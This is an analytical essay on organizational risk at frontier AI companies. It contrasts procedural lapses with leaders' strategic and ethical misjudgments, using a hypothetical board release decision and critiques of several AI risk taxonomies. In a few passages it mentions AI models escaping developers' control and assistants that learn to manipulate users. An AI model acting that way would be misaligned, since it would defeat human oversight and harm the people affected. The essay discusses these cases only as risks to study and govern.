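# Organizational risk categories and the flawed judgment of AI leaders

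## What separates a procedural lapse from bad judgment

Organizational risk is the chance of serious harm from an organization's culture, procedures, structure and oversight. The classic cases come from nuclear plants, space agencies and refineries. Writers on AI safety now apply the idea to companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists it as one of four sources of catastrophe, along with malicious use, an AI race and rogue AIs. The standard examples are leaks, thefts, inadequate tests and warnings that nobody passed on. It is less clear whether the term also covers executives, directors and officials who have the test results and obey their own rules, but still decide badly.

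In November 2026, employees told Axios they feared that company leadership would put profits before safety, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, which doesn't name them. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's recent safety requirements and said they might delay its models. New requirements respond to complaints about procedure, but they only partly address the employees' concern about what their leaders want.

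### Accidents, culture, lapses and misjudgments

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2019), in *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, defined an accident as any "undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss", regardless of who erred or whether anyone did. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses a narrower definition, in which an AI accident occurs when developers with good intentions and reasonable safety practices cause harm without realizing the consequences. Its example is the Mariner 1 spacecraft, which crashed because of one missing hyphen. If a leader knows the odds of disaster and goes ahead, a resulting disaster is an accident by Leveson's definition, since the leader neither wanted nor planned it, but it fits the narrower definition poorly because the leader knew what might follow.

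Safety culture means the shared beliefs and habits that decide how much weight an organization gives to safety in practice. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes a poor safety culture at the Texas City refinery before its explosion, where audits found serious risks but nobody intervened, and managers discouraged staff from reporting problems upward. An expert group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in 1986, after Chernobyl, and defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). The definition requires that safety issues receive, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". The group wrote especially for senior management and placed government at the top of its scheme. It also held that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically, and that safety duties call for "sound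 judgement", so the original idea could cover decisions by senior leaders. However, requiring attention is weaker than requiring the right decision, since a board can consider a danger at length and still choose wrongly.

A procedural lapse is a failure to follow a recognized safeguard or to have one in place. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. Hendrycks and colleagues report that investigators found a procedural failure and poor maintenance of the biosecurity systems. Safety specialists use "lapse" more narrowly. Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses it for forgetting a step, and "violation" for deliberately breaking a rule, usually to get the job done. "Procedural lapse" covers both, as well as cases where nobody wrote the step down.

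HSE uses a different word, "mistake", for doing the wrong thing while believing it is right. Bad judgment by leaders is mostly a mistake in this sense. *Human Error Types* quotes the psychologist James Reason, who located mistakes in the judgment or inference a person uses to choose an objective or the means to reach it. His distinction between objectives and means is a rough guide to two kinds of misjudgment, one about what to aim at and whose interests to sacrifice, and the other about how the world works. It is rough because a leader with an admirable objective can still choose a means that wrongs people.

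A strategic misjudgment is a decision based on a poor assessment of facts, odds, rivals or consequences, given what the leader could know at the time. In January 1986, managers overruled engineers who feared that cold would make the space shuttle *Challenger*'s seals fail, and seven astronauts died in the launch. The managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe, according to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026).

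*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that organizations often underestimate risk systematically, partly because they multiply the small failure probabilities of separate components and then ignore the tiny result. If three safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, multiplying those rates suggests that all three will fail together once in a million. But if the same fault disables all three, the true figure is near one in a hundred, and a leader who relied on the first number was wrong by a factor of ten thousand.

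An ethical misjudgment is a decision that gives the wrong weight to other people's interests or consent, even if its factual assumptions are sound. Real cases are nearly always disputed, so this example is invented. A company correctly forecasts that its new model will help criminals break into the computers of small hospitals, but releases it anyway because the hospitals are not its customers.

### Who the leaders are

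A leader, for these purposes, is an executive, board member or senior official with authority over the development, release or control of frontier AI.

Executives make most of the decisions about a model, up to and including its release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the life of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, which the leadership can approve or reject. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training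 the company's latest model, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Boards can overrule executives, at least on paper. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the non-profit foundation that controls the company, can halt a release. The role of Anthropic's board in releases is less clear. An independent trust can appoint and remove four of its seven directors, and the founders control the vote on the other three. But the law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that release decisions go to the board.

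Officials can set limits or decline to. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. In Congress, by contrast, Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" for lawmakers to put off action until next year, according to IBTimes UK. If he is right, the delay is also a decision by leaders, though it broke no company's rules.

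### The compliance test

One way to sort many of these cases is to ask whether the leaders would still have made the harmful decision if everyone had obeyed every existing rule. If they would have, the fault lies in their judgment or in the rules; otherwise, the failure is a procedural lapse. This compliance test has no standing in law or accident investigation. On the account given above, Sverdlovsk is a procedural lapse, since sound procedure and maintenance would have kept the spores inside. The hospital example is a failure of judgment, provided that no rule forbade the release.

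Harm under full compliance may be a real category. Barkett and colleagues use *Challenger*, the reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX to argue that organizations can complete their safety processes "in full compliance" and still produce a catastrophe. At Boeing, an assessment found each successive change to the flight-control software acceptable. They chose the three cases for their unusually full records, and they acknowledge that such cases can show how the process works but not how often it ends in disaster.

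Delaware's attorney general seems to have considered the same possibility. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* reproduces the conditions for OpenAI, which let the safety committee halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". That power is useful only if a model can stay within every risk threshold and still be wrong to release.

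The main difficulty with the test is that a missing rule can itself count as a lapse. After any disaster, a critic can name a rule that would have prevented it, such as a ban on releases above a certain level of risk, and call its absence a lapse. By that reasoning every misjudgment is a missing safeguard, and the test can't separate the two. The definition of a procedural lapse partly prevents this by counting only "recognized" safeguards, those that the company's own policy, the law or the practice of comparable industries already called for at the time. This restriction helps little in AI because, as Barkett and colleagues point out, the field has no mature standard and common industry practice becomes the baseline. A choice that counts as a lapse at an airline may therefore count as a judgment at an AI company.

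The wording of the rules also causes trouble. OpenAI's framework bars the deployment of models that reach its "High" capability threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Somebody has to decide what is sufficient, so following the rule requires judgment. A rule can also permit the choice being questioned. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The leaders who benefit from such a clause also approve it. When a decision passes the compliance test, an assessment should therefore still examine who wrote the rules and why.

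### A board decision

In a hypothetical case, the board of an AI company meets to decide whether to release a model more capable than any before it. The company has completed every test its policy requires, the directors have read the results, and nobody has hidden anything. The directors estimate a 5% chance that the model leads to a catastrophe that kills millions of people. They approve the release, believing that a less careful rival will do worse if they hold back.

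Neither belief is far-fetched. Paul Christiano, a researcher on keeping AI under human control, joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026. He said at the time that the risk of an irreversible loss of control was substantial and possibly very near, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make it acceptable. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). As for the rival, KTVU quotes Amodei's essay announcing his delay as saying that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Unlike the imaginary board, he chose to slow down, and he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

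The board's decision mixes factual beliefs with a moral choice. The 5% is a factual belief that the directors infer from tests that don't measure it directly, and the real figure might be 1% or 20%. The claim about the rival is also factual, and it depends on two probabilities. Let *q* be the chance that the rival releases its model if the board refuses, and *r* the chance that the rival's model then causes a catastrophe. The risk from refusing is *q* × *r*. If *q* is 90% and *r* is 10%, that risk is 9%, and approval at 5% looks better. If *q* is 50% and *r* is 8%, the risk is 4%, and approval is the worse option even though the rival is still the more dangerous developer.

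The comparison also assumes that approval keeps the rival's model off the market. If the rival instead remains 90% likely to release a model with a 10% risk, and the two models' risks are independent, approval raises the chance of at least one catastrophe from 9% to about 13.6%. A board that never asked whether its release would stop anyone else from releasing a model has made a strategic misjudgment, however good its test results were.

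Suppose the directors are right that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if they approve the release and 9% if they refuse, and that they have no other option. Someone who judges acts only by their total consequences would tell them to approve it. Someone else would object that approval exposes millions of people to a 5% risk without their consent, that many of them gain little from the model while the shareholders gain a great deal, and that the rival would be responsible for any catastrophe it caused. More testing will not settle that disagreement, so if the directors are wrong here, their error is ethical. In practice, the moral and factual questions are hard to separate, because a board that wants to release a model has a motive to overestimate the risk from its competitor.

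The board itself estimates a nineteen-in-twenty chance that its decision will not end in catastrophe. Neither outcome would by itself show whether the decision was sound or reckless.

### What the classification changes

An investigator who suspects a lapse looks for the failed step in test records, access logs and maintenance reports. At the imaginary company those records are in order, so the investigator would find nothing. To examine the judgment, someone would have to read the minutes and ask where the 5% came from, who dissented and which alternatives the directors considered. The result would also be less certain. Reason writes, in a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, that mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods and remain "a matter of debate" even after someone detects them.

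The classification also affects who is held responsible. If a test was skipped, the person who skipped it is responsible, or the manager who left no time for it. If an informed board made a bad decision, the people who voted for it are responsible, and they need to be judged against some standard. Delaware set part of that standard for OpenAI. WGMD reports that on safety and security issues, directors of the commercial company must consider only its mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. A director who followed this rule could still misjudge the risks, but one who approved a dangerous release to please investors would have broken the rule as well as made an ethical misjudgment.

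The categories differ most in their remedies. HSE recommends better design to prevent slips and forgotten steps, practical rules and better detection to prevent violations, and training based on good procedures to prevent mistakes. It concedes that some errors are hard to place in a single category and need several remedies at once. Its advice on mistakes suits a technician with an unfamiliar valve better than a board deciding whether to release a model unlike any before it, because nobody has a proven procedure for that decision. Better forecasts and outside evaluators might correct a strategic misjudgment, but they would do little about an ethical one. An ethical remedy has to change whose interests count, through a veto held by people outside the company or a legal limit on the risk it may impose.

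Barkett and colleagues doubt that new rules alone would be enough, even in the cases they study, and want safety staff to have the power to halt deployment without being overridden by managers under pressure to ship. Their proposal addresses what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs as normal because no disaster has yet followed. Leaders in such an organization no longer recognize the danger. The imaginary board did recognize it and estimated it at 5%, so an independent body with the power to halt the release would have done so only if its members had weighed that 5% differently.

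## What Hendrycks and colleagues put under organizational risks

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their overview of catastrophic AI risks for a wide audience, and they warn in a footnote that they simplify. In some of the examples in their chapter on organizational risks, nobody noticed a mistake in time, while in others senior people heard a clear warning and went ahead anyway. The chapter puts both kinds of failure under one label, which suits only the unnoticed mistakes.

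### Four kinds of cause

The paper assigns a different kind of cause to each of its four sources of risk. Malicious use has an intentional cause, since somebody uses an AI system to do harm. An AI race has an environmental cause, because competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems even though this serves nobody's interests. Organizational risks have an accidental cause, which is the complexity of AI systems and of the organizations that develop them. Rogue AIs have an internal cause, because the danger comes from the system itself.

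The imaginary board that approves a release at a 5% risk of catastrophe doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. The directors don't intend a catastrophe, and their fear of a rival makes the cause partly environmental. But if they had no rival and approved the release because they expected it to be profitable, the only label left for a human cause would be "accidental", which is an odd word for a danger they had estimated in advance and accepted.

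The paper's conclusion calls the four risk categories "proximate" causes, meaning the ones nearest to the harm. A leader's decision usually comes months earlier. If a company releases a model with weak safeguards and a criminal later uses it in an attack, the proximate cause is the criminal, and the executives who approved the safeguards get less attention.

Hendrycks and his co-authors treat the categories as connected. They describe how a race might lead a company to spend less on information security, after which one of its systems leaks and a malicious user gets hold of it. This example involves three of the four causes, but the scheme has no separate term for the company's decision to spend less on security.

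### Lapses and judgments among the examples

The clearest lapse in the chapter took place at OpenAI. Researchers were training a model to produce helpful, uplifting text using a reward, a numerical score for the quality of each output. While cleaning up the code, they accidentally reversed the score's sign. Training then pushed the model toward the outputs it should have avoided, and it produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight without anyone stopping it. Correct code would have prevented this, and the error did not depend on a decision by any executive.

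Several of the industrial accidents are similar. At Three Mile Island, a yellow maintenance tag covered the position lights for some valves, so the operators didn't notice that a critical valve was closed. At Chernobyl, an ill-prepared night shift mishandled a safety test, although Hendrycks and colleagues also mention flaws in the reactor's design and operating procedures, which the night shift didn't cause. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk is another example, but they don't discuss the decision to handle anthrax in a city, which was a matter of judgment regardless of how well the staff maintained the equipment.

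The missile codes are harder to classify. Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, said that until 1977 the US Air Force set the codes that unlocked its intercontinental missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force has denied it, and the article that the paper cites for the story includes the denial in its headline. If Blair was right, the choice of zeros was a violation if a unit wanted to save itself trouble, but a strategic choice, perhaps a bad one, if commanders feared a delayed launch more than an unauthorized one. The chapter attributes the episode only to "human factors", which covers both.

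Before the first test of an atomic bomb in July 1945, a senior scientist on the Manhattan Project calculated that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and burn the whole planet. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the bomb, thought the calculation was probably wrong but remained deeply concerned, and his team kept checking and debating it until the day of the test. Hendrycks and his co-authors present this as a case of researchers knowingly accepting a non-negligible chance of extinction, and conclude that it shows the need for a robust safety culture.

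That conclusion doesn't follow easily from the facts they give. Elsewhere in the chapter they recommend a questioning attitude, open discussion of risks and attention to the worst case, and Oppenheimer's team appears to have had all three. But the team had not agreed on how large a chance of extinction is acceptable, or on who may accept it for everyone else. A better safety culture might have produced a better calculation, but it would not have settled either question.

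The *Challenger* disaster also involved poor judgment. The chapter attributes it to "organizational negligence" and, in the next sentence, to "errors in judgment and insufficient safety precautions". It later adds that the launch went ahead despite evidence of potentially fatal flaws, which was a decision rather than a missing precaution.

Other examples are products that people first thought safe, including lead paint, asbestos, radium and tobacco. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that serious flaws can take years to discover, so companies should introduce new technologies slowly. But they also write that the "Radium Girls" were told the material was safe to put in their mouths, and that tobacco was marketed as harmless. If the people who gave those assurances believed them, the harm came from an undiscovered flaw, but if they knew better, it came from an ethical misjudgment or something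 worse, which a slower introduction would not have corrected.

### The chief risk officer's two warnings

The chapter discusses leaders most fully in a short story called "Weak Safety Culture". In the story, an AI company is considering whether to train a new model. Its chief risk officer, hired only to comply with regulation, warns that the previous model was worryingly good at hacking. The officer adds that the company's safeguards against misuse are promising but not robust enough for a much more capable model.

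The other executives are not concerned. They say that the existing procedures work well enough, that competitors have done much less, and that research will have improved the safeguards by the time of release. The risk officer is outnumbered and reluctantly signs off.

A few months after the release, police arrest a hacker who used the model to attack a large bank. He failed, but he got further than any hacker before him despite having little experience. The company blocks the particular kind of help he used but changes nothing fundamental.

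Then the executives consider an even larger model. The risk officer says that the safeguards have proved insufficient and asks for a delay so that research can improve them. The others reply that the hacker was unsuccessful, that the company fixed the problem quickly, and that nobody can foresee everything. The chief executive points out that the officer gave the same warning last time and it turned out fine. The officer resigns but cannot criticize the company publicly because of a non-disparagement agreement. A more agreeable successor quickly approves the plan. A month after the new model's release, news breaks that terrorists have used it to steal nuclear and biological secrets from government systems.

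Nobody in this story breaks a rule. The company employs and consults the risk officer that regulation requires, and it tests the model. It also hears the warning twice, so communication doesn't fail, at least inside the company. By the compliance test, the fault lies in the executives' judgment or in rules that let them overrule the only person who objected.

The executives reason poorly, and their mistakes are easy to identify in the story. Competitors doing less is no evidence that the company does enough. The claim that research will improve the safeguards in time would justify training the model only if the executives were prepared to hold it back if the research failed, and none of them offers to. The chief executive makes the worst of the three arguments by treating a near miss as a success.

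Some invented numbers show the size of that mistake. Suppose that before the first release the executives thought their safeguards equally likely to be good or poor. With good safeguards, the chance of a disaster was 2% and the chance of a near miss was 5%. With poor ones, the chances were 30% and 40%. If the executives consider only that no disaster occurred, their confidence that the safeguards are good should rise from 50% to about 58%. But a near miss did occur, which is eight times as likely with poor safeguards, so their confidence should instead fall to about 11%. The next model is also more capable, which makes the earlier experience even less reassuring.

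This is strategic misjudgment, and the story portrays it well. Ethical misjudgment is harder to find. No executive says that an attack is likely but the profits are worth it. They all seem to believe that things will work out, so the story doesn't show how Hendrycks and colleagues would classify a company whose leaders agreed with the risk officer and released the model anyway.

The title also attributes the fault to the company's culture rather than to the people who made the decision. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes a safety culture as a frame that makes it legitimate to question assumptions or refuse to proceed, but not as a mechanism that itself stops work. The risk officer did question assumptions, and a stronger culture might have made the other executives listen, but the officer also lacked the authority to stop them.

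### Remedies aimed at leaders

Many of the paper's recommendations, such as outside testers, incident response plans and better information security, would suit any hazardous industry. Several others concern leaders directly. Hendrycks and colleagues say decisions to train a model or expand its deployment should not depend on the "whims" of a chief executive. A chief risk officer should review these decisions carefully, and it should be clear who is ultimately responsible, so that decision-makers can be held to account. An internal audit team should assess the company's risk management and report directly to the board. The paper also recommends separating duties so that no individual has undue influence over the whole system.

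The company in the story already satisfies part of this list, since it has a chief risk officer who reviews both decisions. The paper recommends this review but doesn't give the officer a veto. An audit team might have helped by taking the officer's concerns to the board, but only if the directors were less complacent than the executives. The board never appears in the story.

A stricter proposal would have made more difference. It would require companies to present evidence, before they begin training, that their plans are safe and that they have sound procedures for making later decisions. This would have shifted the burden of proof from the risk officer, who could not show from a limited evaluation that the next model was dangerous, to the executives, who could not have shown that it was safe. The proposal doesn't specify who would judge the evidence, and if the same executives did, they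 would presumably have found it sufficient.

The chapter ends by describing an ideal world where cautious people with a security mindset lead every AI laboratory. Executives there are not "optimistic by nature", avoid wishful thinking about safety, and don't dismiss smaller failures or harms to society as a necessary part of doing business. This is the closest the chapter comes to discussing leaders' judgment and values, but it doesn't explain how a company would find such executives or remove unsuitable ones.

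### Rivals, recklessness and well-run companies

Hendrycks and colleagues separate organizational risks from an AI race by citing disasters that happened without a race. They write that the space race had largely died down by 1986, when *Challenger* exploded. The website for a textbook Hendrycks published later includes a review question in *Organizational Risks* whose model answer attributes the disaster to negligence, "not competition".

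An organization can be under pressure without a rival, though. The same chapter describes a culture in which keeping up the pace of launches overtook safety, and Diane Vaughan, whose history of the decision it cites, attributes the decision in large part to this production pressure. If the pressure came from a schedule rather than from competition with the Soviet Union, then people at the top had set that schedule or agreed to it. *Challenger* is therefore a better example of leaders' judgment than the chapter suggests, but it also makes the two categories harder to separate. AI companies have both rivals and schedules, and in practice it may be impossible to tell which of the two led to a rushed release.

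The line between organizational risks and malicious use is also unclear. Early in its chapter on malicious use, the paper describes a research team that is excited about an AI system with biological skills and releases it freely, hoping to save lives. Other groups think the release is too dangerous, but it takes only one group to act, so the least cautious one decides for everybody. If someone then uses the system to build a biological weapon, nobody can undo the release. The paper calls this recklessness and says it can be as dangerous as malice.

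The research team and the executives in "Weak Safety Culture" each underestimate a danger that others have seen and release a model that somebody else might use to do terrible harm. The team's decision appears under an intentional cause and the executives' under an accidental one, although neither group intended harm or made a slip.

A careful company can also have the wrong strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that most AI researchers do not understand how to reduce the overall risk from AI, because work that makes a system safer in one respect often makes it more capable in general. For example, training a model to satisfy its users makes it less likely to produce toxic language, but users also prefer smarter assistants, so the same training makes it better at planning and writing code. Suppose such work halves the chance that a criminal gets useful help from the model but triples the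 damage he can do with it. The expected harm rises by half, yet a company that tracks only the number of successful misuses will record an improvement.

The chapter's remedy is to measure safety and capabilities together instead of relying on intuition and authority. That would expose a mistake about training methods, but a board could not use it to determine whether to build the model at all, or whether a rival will really release something worse.

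According to the online essay *Safety culture for AI is important*, a safety culture also usually requires agreement about the risks, which is generally missing in AI. Everyone at a nuclear plant wants to prevent a meltdown, but an AI company might be scrupulous about leaks and offensive language while its leaders regard loss of control as science fiction. Its staff would report every anomaly they recognized, but the company would still be unprepared for the danger its leaders had dismissed.

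The board that accepts a 5% risk has a different problem, because it recognizes the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues say a strong safety culture involves commitment from leaders, personal responsibility and open discussion without fear of retribution, and the board's company could have all of these. The release would still fail their demand for positive evidence of safety. It would also fail a standard in their chapter on the AI race, that systems should ideally be deployed only when catastrophic risks are negligible. An appendix gives "under 0.001% per century" as an example of negligible, though that figure refers to existential risks, from which humanity could not recover. The paper therefore contains grounds for condemning the board's decision, but most of them are outside its account of how organizations fail.

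On its own, the chapter on organizational risks clearly covers executives who dismiss a warning, but it has much less about those who accept the warning and proceed anyway. A reader guided by the word "accidental" and most of the examples would look for a step that failed, but neither case necessarily involves one.

### The 2025 textbook

Hendrycks's 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, repeats the chapter and its story almost word for word. It leaves out the recommendations and the ideal vision that followed them, so its discussion of organizational risks does not include the lines about whims and optimism.

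A later chapter on governance covers some of that material in a stronger form. A company's bylaws could give its board the power to veto the deployment of a new model. The board might consider candidates' views on the risks of AI before appointing executives, and it can replace a chief executive. These measures provide the veto and the way of selecting leaders that the earlier list lacked. The textbook also recommends an audit team that is independent of management, partly so that executives and directors get the information they need to make good decisions. That would help leaders who lack information more than those who have it and still reach the wrong conclusions.

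The textbook loosely matches organizational risks with its chapter on safety engineering and malicious use with its chapter on governance, though it describes the match as imperfect. The tools for controlling boards and executives are in the governance chapter, so they are matched with malicious use rather than organizational risks. The 2023 paper lists putting profit before safety under the AI race, but the textbook's introduction treats preventing it as a task for safety culture.

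In the chapter on safety engineering, Hendrycks also warns against focusing on the event immediately before an accident. If guests keep spilling drinks at a crowded venue, asking the clumsy ones to be careful will help less than inviting fewer people or finding a bigger room. The organizer makes those more important decisions, and at an AI company its leaders would make them. This warning is hard to reconcile with a scheme that sorts risks by their proximate causes.

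The governance chapter has a separate term for bad values among leaders, "top-down misuse", which it applies to officials and elites who use AI "to pursue negative outcomes". One example is a small group that uses powerful AI to lock in its own values without considering the interests of the rest of humanity. The definition fits a tyrant better than a board or government that sincerely believes its values are best for everyone, because such leaders would not regard the outcome as negative.

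## How other AI risk taxonomies classify the same decision

The board's decision to release a model at a 5% risk of catastrophe doesn't clearly fit any of the four causes that Hendrycks and colleagues use. That may be a peculiarity of their scheme. Other taxonomies sort risks by different rules, and some handle the decision better. To compare them, suppose that the catastrophe happens and somebody has to classify it. As before, the directors had full test results, broke no rule, and believed that a less careful rival would do worse.

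### Entity, intent and timing

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain the AI Risk Repository, a public database. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database contains 1,725 risks extracted from 74 earlier frameworks. The risks are classified by cause and by kind of harm.

The causal classification covers entity, intent and timing. The entity is "human" if a person's decision or action causes the risk, and "AI" if an AI system's does. The intent depends on whether the risk results from an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. The timing is before or after deployment. Each part also has an "other" option for risks that are unclear or fit more than one answer.

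"Human" seems to be the right entity because the board made the decision, but if the model escapes its developers' control and does the damage itself, "AI" and "other" also fit. The 2026 paper defines "other" to include risks that arise from the interaction of humans and AI rather than from either alone. The repository's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, has a shorter definition that doesn't mention interaction, so a coder who uses the website might choose differently from one who uses the paper. If a criminal uses the model to do the damage, the entity is human, but that human may be the criminal rather than the board.

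The wording of a risk also matters, because the team tried to code each one as its source presented it, without adding interpretations. The same events could count as human if described as "directors release a model they consider dangerous," but as AI if described as "an advanced model escapes control after its release."

Intent is harder to classify, since the directors intended the release but not the harm. The definition depends on what people expect, not on what they want. The directors put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, so they didn't expect one in the everyday sense, and a coder who thinks about the catastrophe will choose "unintentional". But Slattery and colleagues define an AI risk as the *possibility* of an unfortunate occurrence, and the directors were certain that this possibility existed. A coder who thinks about the risk could therefore choose "intentional".

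The definition sets no minimum probability for an outcome to count as expected. If the minimum is 50%, a board that goes ahead despite a 40% chance of the outcome gets the same code as a board that goes ahead despite a 5% chance, or an engineer who publishes the wrong version of a model by mistake.

Coding by timing also hides the decision. The board meets before deployment and the harm comes afterwards, so most coders would probably choose "post-deployment". The team chose it for 62% of the risks it coded, and "pre-deployment" for only 13%. Slattery and colleagues suggest that too much attention to the later stage may hide threats from development itself, and they note that pre-deployment risks caused by humans get minimal attention. Those risks include a board's deliberations before a release.

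The most likely code for the board is therefore human, unintentional and post-deployment, but each part is open to dispute. Nobody knows how often coders would disagree, because a single reviewer coded each risk, consulting the team where necessary, and the team has not formally tested whether outsiders can apply the categories reliably. Intent often seems unclear, since 35% of the coded risks are intentional, 35% are unintentional and about 30% are "other".

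The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, now applies the same categories to real events as well as imagined risks. An automatic process based on the work of Simon Mylius assigns the codes. An automatic process working only from news reports of a disaster would probably have plenty of information about the harm and very little about the board meeting that preceded it.

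### The kind of harm

The repository's other classification has seven domains of harm and 24 subdomains. The subdomain that best fits the board's decision depends mostly on what kind of catastrophe follows, so identical deliberations by the directors could end up in different subdomains. The best match is cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm if terrorists use the model to make a pathogen, but AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones if the model escapes control.

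Two subdomains under socioeconomic and environmental harm fit the decision more closely. "Competitive dynamics" covers developers or states that race to maximize their strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The board's fear of a rival fits this subdomain, at least partly. But the directors say they want to prevent a worse release, not to gain an advantage, so a coder who believes them might look for another category. If the company had no rivals, this subdomain would not apply.

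"Governance failure" covers inadequate regulation and oversight mechanisms that "fail to keep pace with AI development". This could include a company's board, which is an oversight mechanism, but this board did keep pace. It met before the release, had the evidence and could have refused. A coder could call its oversight inadequate only after concluding that the decision was wrong, which goes beyond classifying it.

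Both subdomains are small. A preprint of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which covers 1,612 risks from 65 frameworks, assigns 4% of the risks to governance failure and 1% to competitive dynamics. However, 30% of the frameworks mention governance failure and 21% mention competitive dynamics. A framework can still mention competition without considering how one company's leaders should respond to it.

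A user can combine the two classifications to search, for example, for governance failures with a human cause. This would group the board's decision with more similar cases. But neither classification records who made the decision, what that person knew or whether anyone objected. The repository was not designed to judge decisions, and its sources may contain details that its codes leave out.

Some newer frameworks classify risks differently. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists nine additions from December 2025. One, by the Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI, has four types of risk: misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risk. It treats governance as one of six stages in managing those risks. There, the board's decision would presumably be part of risk management rather than a risk itself. Another, by Chin, describes risks by seven attributes,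 including intent and competency. Rating these two separately could in principle distinguish leaders who mean well but decide badly from leaders who mean harm.

### Who is accountable

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) use a different rule in *TASRA*. They classify large-scale harms by whose actions led to the risk, whether those actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. They borrow their method from fault tree analysis, in which engineers start with a failure and divide its possible causes into branches. If the branches at every step cover all the possibilities, every failure has a place in the tree. Critch and Russell admit that covering every case doesn't make a taxonomy useful, since one could also sort disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month. They chose accountability because it helps show where to look for new risks and which policies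 might work.

The taxonomy's first type is diffusion of responsibility, where no single institution is mainly responsible for the technology. Its example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and briefly wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market. The board's company built and released its own model, so this type doesn't fit, even if a rival influenced the decision. Another type covers technology whose impact is "bigger than expected", such as a counselling chatbot that spreads far beyond its test group. This type doesn't fit either, because the directors expected a large impact.

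"Worse than expected" is closer, because it covers large, well-intentioned interventions that go wrong. In one of Critch and Russell's illustrative stories, a technology company releases an assistant that drafts replies to emails and explains its suggestions. The assistant learns from users' choices, and users accept more suggestions when it makes them nervous about offending people. Over several years, many users become anxious and distrustful. The company never intended this, and its staff later wish they had asked users how they felt about their email instead of only measuring product use.

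The company's mistake is a strategic misjudgment, because it took use as a sign of benefit without checking. The board's case is less straightforward, because the directors had considered the possibility of catastrophe. The outcome was worse than the one they thought most likely, but that is true whenever someone loses a gamble they expected to win. If "worse than expected" includes all such cases, it covers both leaders who never imagined the danger and leaders who estimated it carefully and accepted it. A regulator would want to distinguish the two, because better forecasting would mainly help the first.

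"Willful indifference" is the nearest type to an ethical misjudgment. It applies when the creators of a technology are "unconcerned about its moral consequences". Critch and Russell imagine a company called X-corp whose automated testing system finds that it can attract more users by making them cause problems for each other that only X-corp's products can solve. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. One of them arranges an outside audit, but the auditors can't make sense of the system, which no regulation requires the company to make intelligible, and they find no fault.

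X-corp therefore passes the compliance test, since its leaders could have obeyed every existing rule and still harmed their users. In the story, the failure comes from their indifference, though no specific executive is shown deciding to ignore the complaints. The hypothetical company that releases a hacking tool because small hospitals are not its customers would fit this category more clearly, since its leaders correctly forecast the harm and dismissed it.

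The directors who fear a rival are harder to classify because they are very concerned about the consequences and think that approval will save lives. If they are wrong to impose a 5% risk on people who never agreed to it, they have made an ethical error, but not out of indifference, since people who care about others can still give too little weight to their consent. Neither type covers leaders who foresee a danger, take it seriously and wrongly conclude that they are entitled to accept it for everyone else.

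A decision is also hard to classify when directors support it for different reasons. Critch and Russell criticize an earlier taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy because it assumes that the creators of an AI system share one intention. Their criticism mainly concerns multiple systems with different creators, but directors of one company can also differ in their intentions. One might vote for release because she fears the rival, and another because he owns shares. In Critch and Russell's taxonomy, her vote would fall under "worse than expected" and his under "willful indifference". The MIT repository's causal classification, which started from Yampolskiy's taxonomy, also allows only one value for intent per risk.

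### Misuse, accident or structure

Writers on AI policy have often divided risks more simply into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, define misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly when they have malicious motives, and accidents as harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. They argue that both perspectives tend to focus on the last step before the harm, such as a person misusing the technology or a system malfunctioning. They propose a third perspective, structure, which considers how technology changes the environment in which people make decisions and how that environment affects their use of the technology.

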